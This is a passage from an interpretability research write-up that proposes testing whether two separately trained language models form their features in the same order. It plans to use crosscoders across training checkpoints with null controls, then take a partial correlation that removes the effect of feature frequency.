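No published study seems to have matched features between two separately trained models and compared the order in which they appear. The nearest evidence compares overall patterns of development, which two models could share while forming their individual features in different orders. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* repeats its analysis on two more seeds of Pythia-160M and on a GPT-2 model, and finds that new features begin to form around step 1,000 in all of them. The Pythia runs share their training settings, which could explain why their timing matches, so GPT-2 is the more informative case. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds broadly similar development in four seeds of a small model, measured by how parts of the model respond to changes in the data. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*,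 used SAEs to find when features for categories emerge across checkpoints and model sizes.

To settle this, one could train a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints of both models, so that each latent has the same index in every checkpoint. Jiralerspong and Bricken have already trained crosscoders on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from different model families, but with only one checkpoint per model. Two seeds of Pythia-160M would be a good start because they share a tokenizer. But many features form around step 1,000, where Pythia's checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart, and features that appear between the same two checkpoints would be tied in order of appearance. Stanford's GPT-2 models should produce fewer ties because they have 609 checkpoints to Pythia's 154.

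The crosscoder itself could create some of the agreement. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard training objective overestimates how much two independently trained models share. To see how many shared latents arise by chance, one could train a control crosscoder on activations that pair each token in one model with a random token in the other. Similarly, *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, accepts a crosscoder's differences between conditions only if there are at least twice as many as in a null crosscoder.

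Next, the experiment has to establish when each feature first appears in each model. This could be the first checkpoint at which a newly trained linear probe predicts the latent's activity with a fixed accuracy, such as an AUROC of 0.9. The threshold has to be the same for both models. In Liu and colleagues' tests of skills, agreement between the models was much lower when the threshold depended on each model's own best score. Scaling each latent's decoder length to a maximum of 1 would cause the same problem. Features that already meet the threshold at step 0 should be left out, because they would all have the same starting point and inflate the correlation.

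The last step is to correlate the two orders and remove the effect of frequency. Let r_AB be the rank correlation between the birth dates in models A and B, and let r_AF and r_BF be the correlations of those dates with how often each feature is active in the training text. The partial correlation is

r = (r_AB − r_AF · r_BF) / √((1 − r_AF²)(1 − r_BF²))

Suppose r_AB is 0.81. If frequency has a correlation of −0.9 with the birth dates in both models, the partial correlation is zero, and frequency alone could explain the shared order. If those correlations are −0.7 instead, the partial correlation is 0.63, and frequency alone doesn't explain the shared order.

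Even two identical models wouldn't have a correlation of 1, because crosscoders trained from different seeds would give different birth dates for some features. Researchers could estimate the highest correlation to expect by training two crosscoders on the same model, matching their latents and correlating the birth dates. If that maximum were 0.7, a correlation of 0.63 between two different models would mean that they form their features in nearly the same order.
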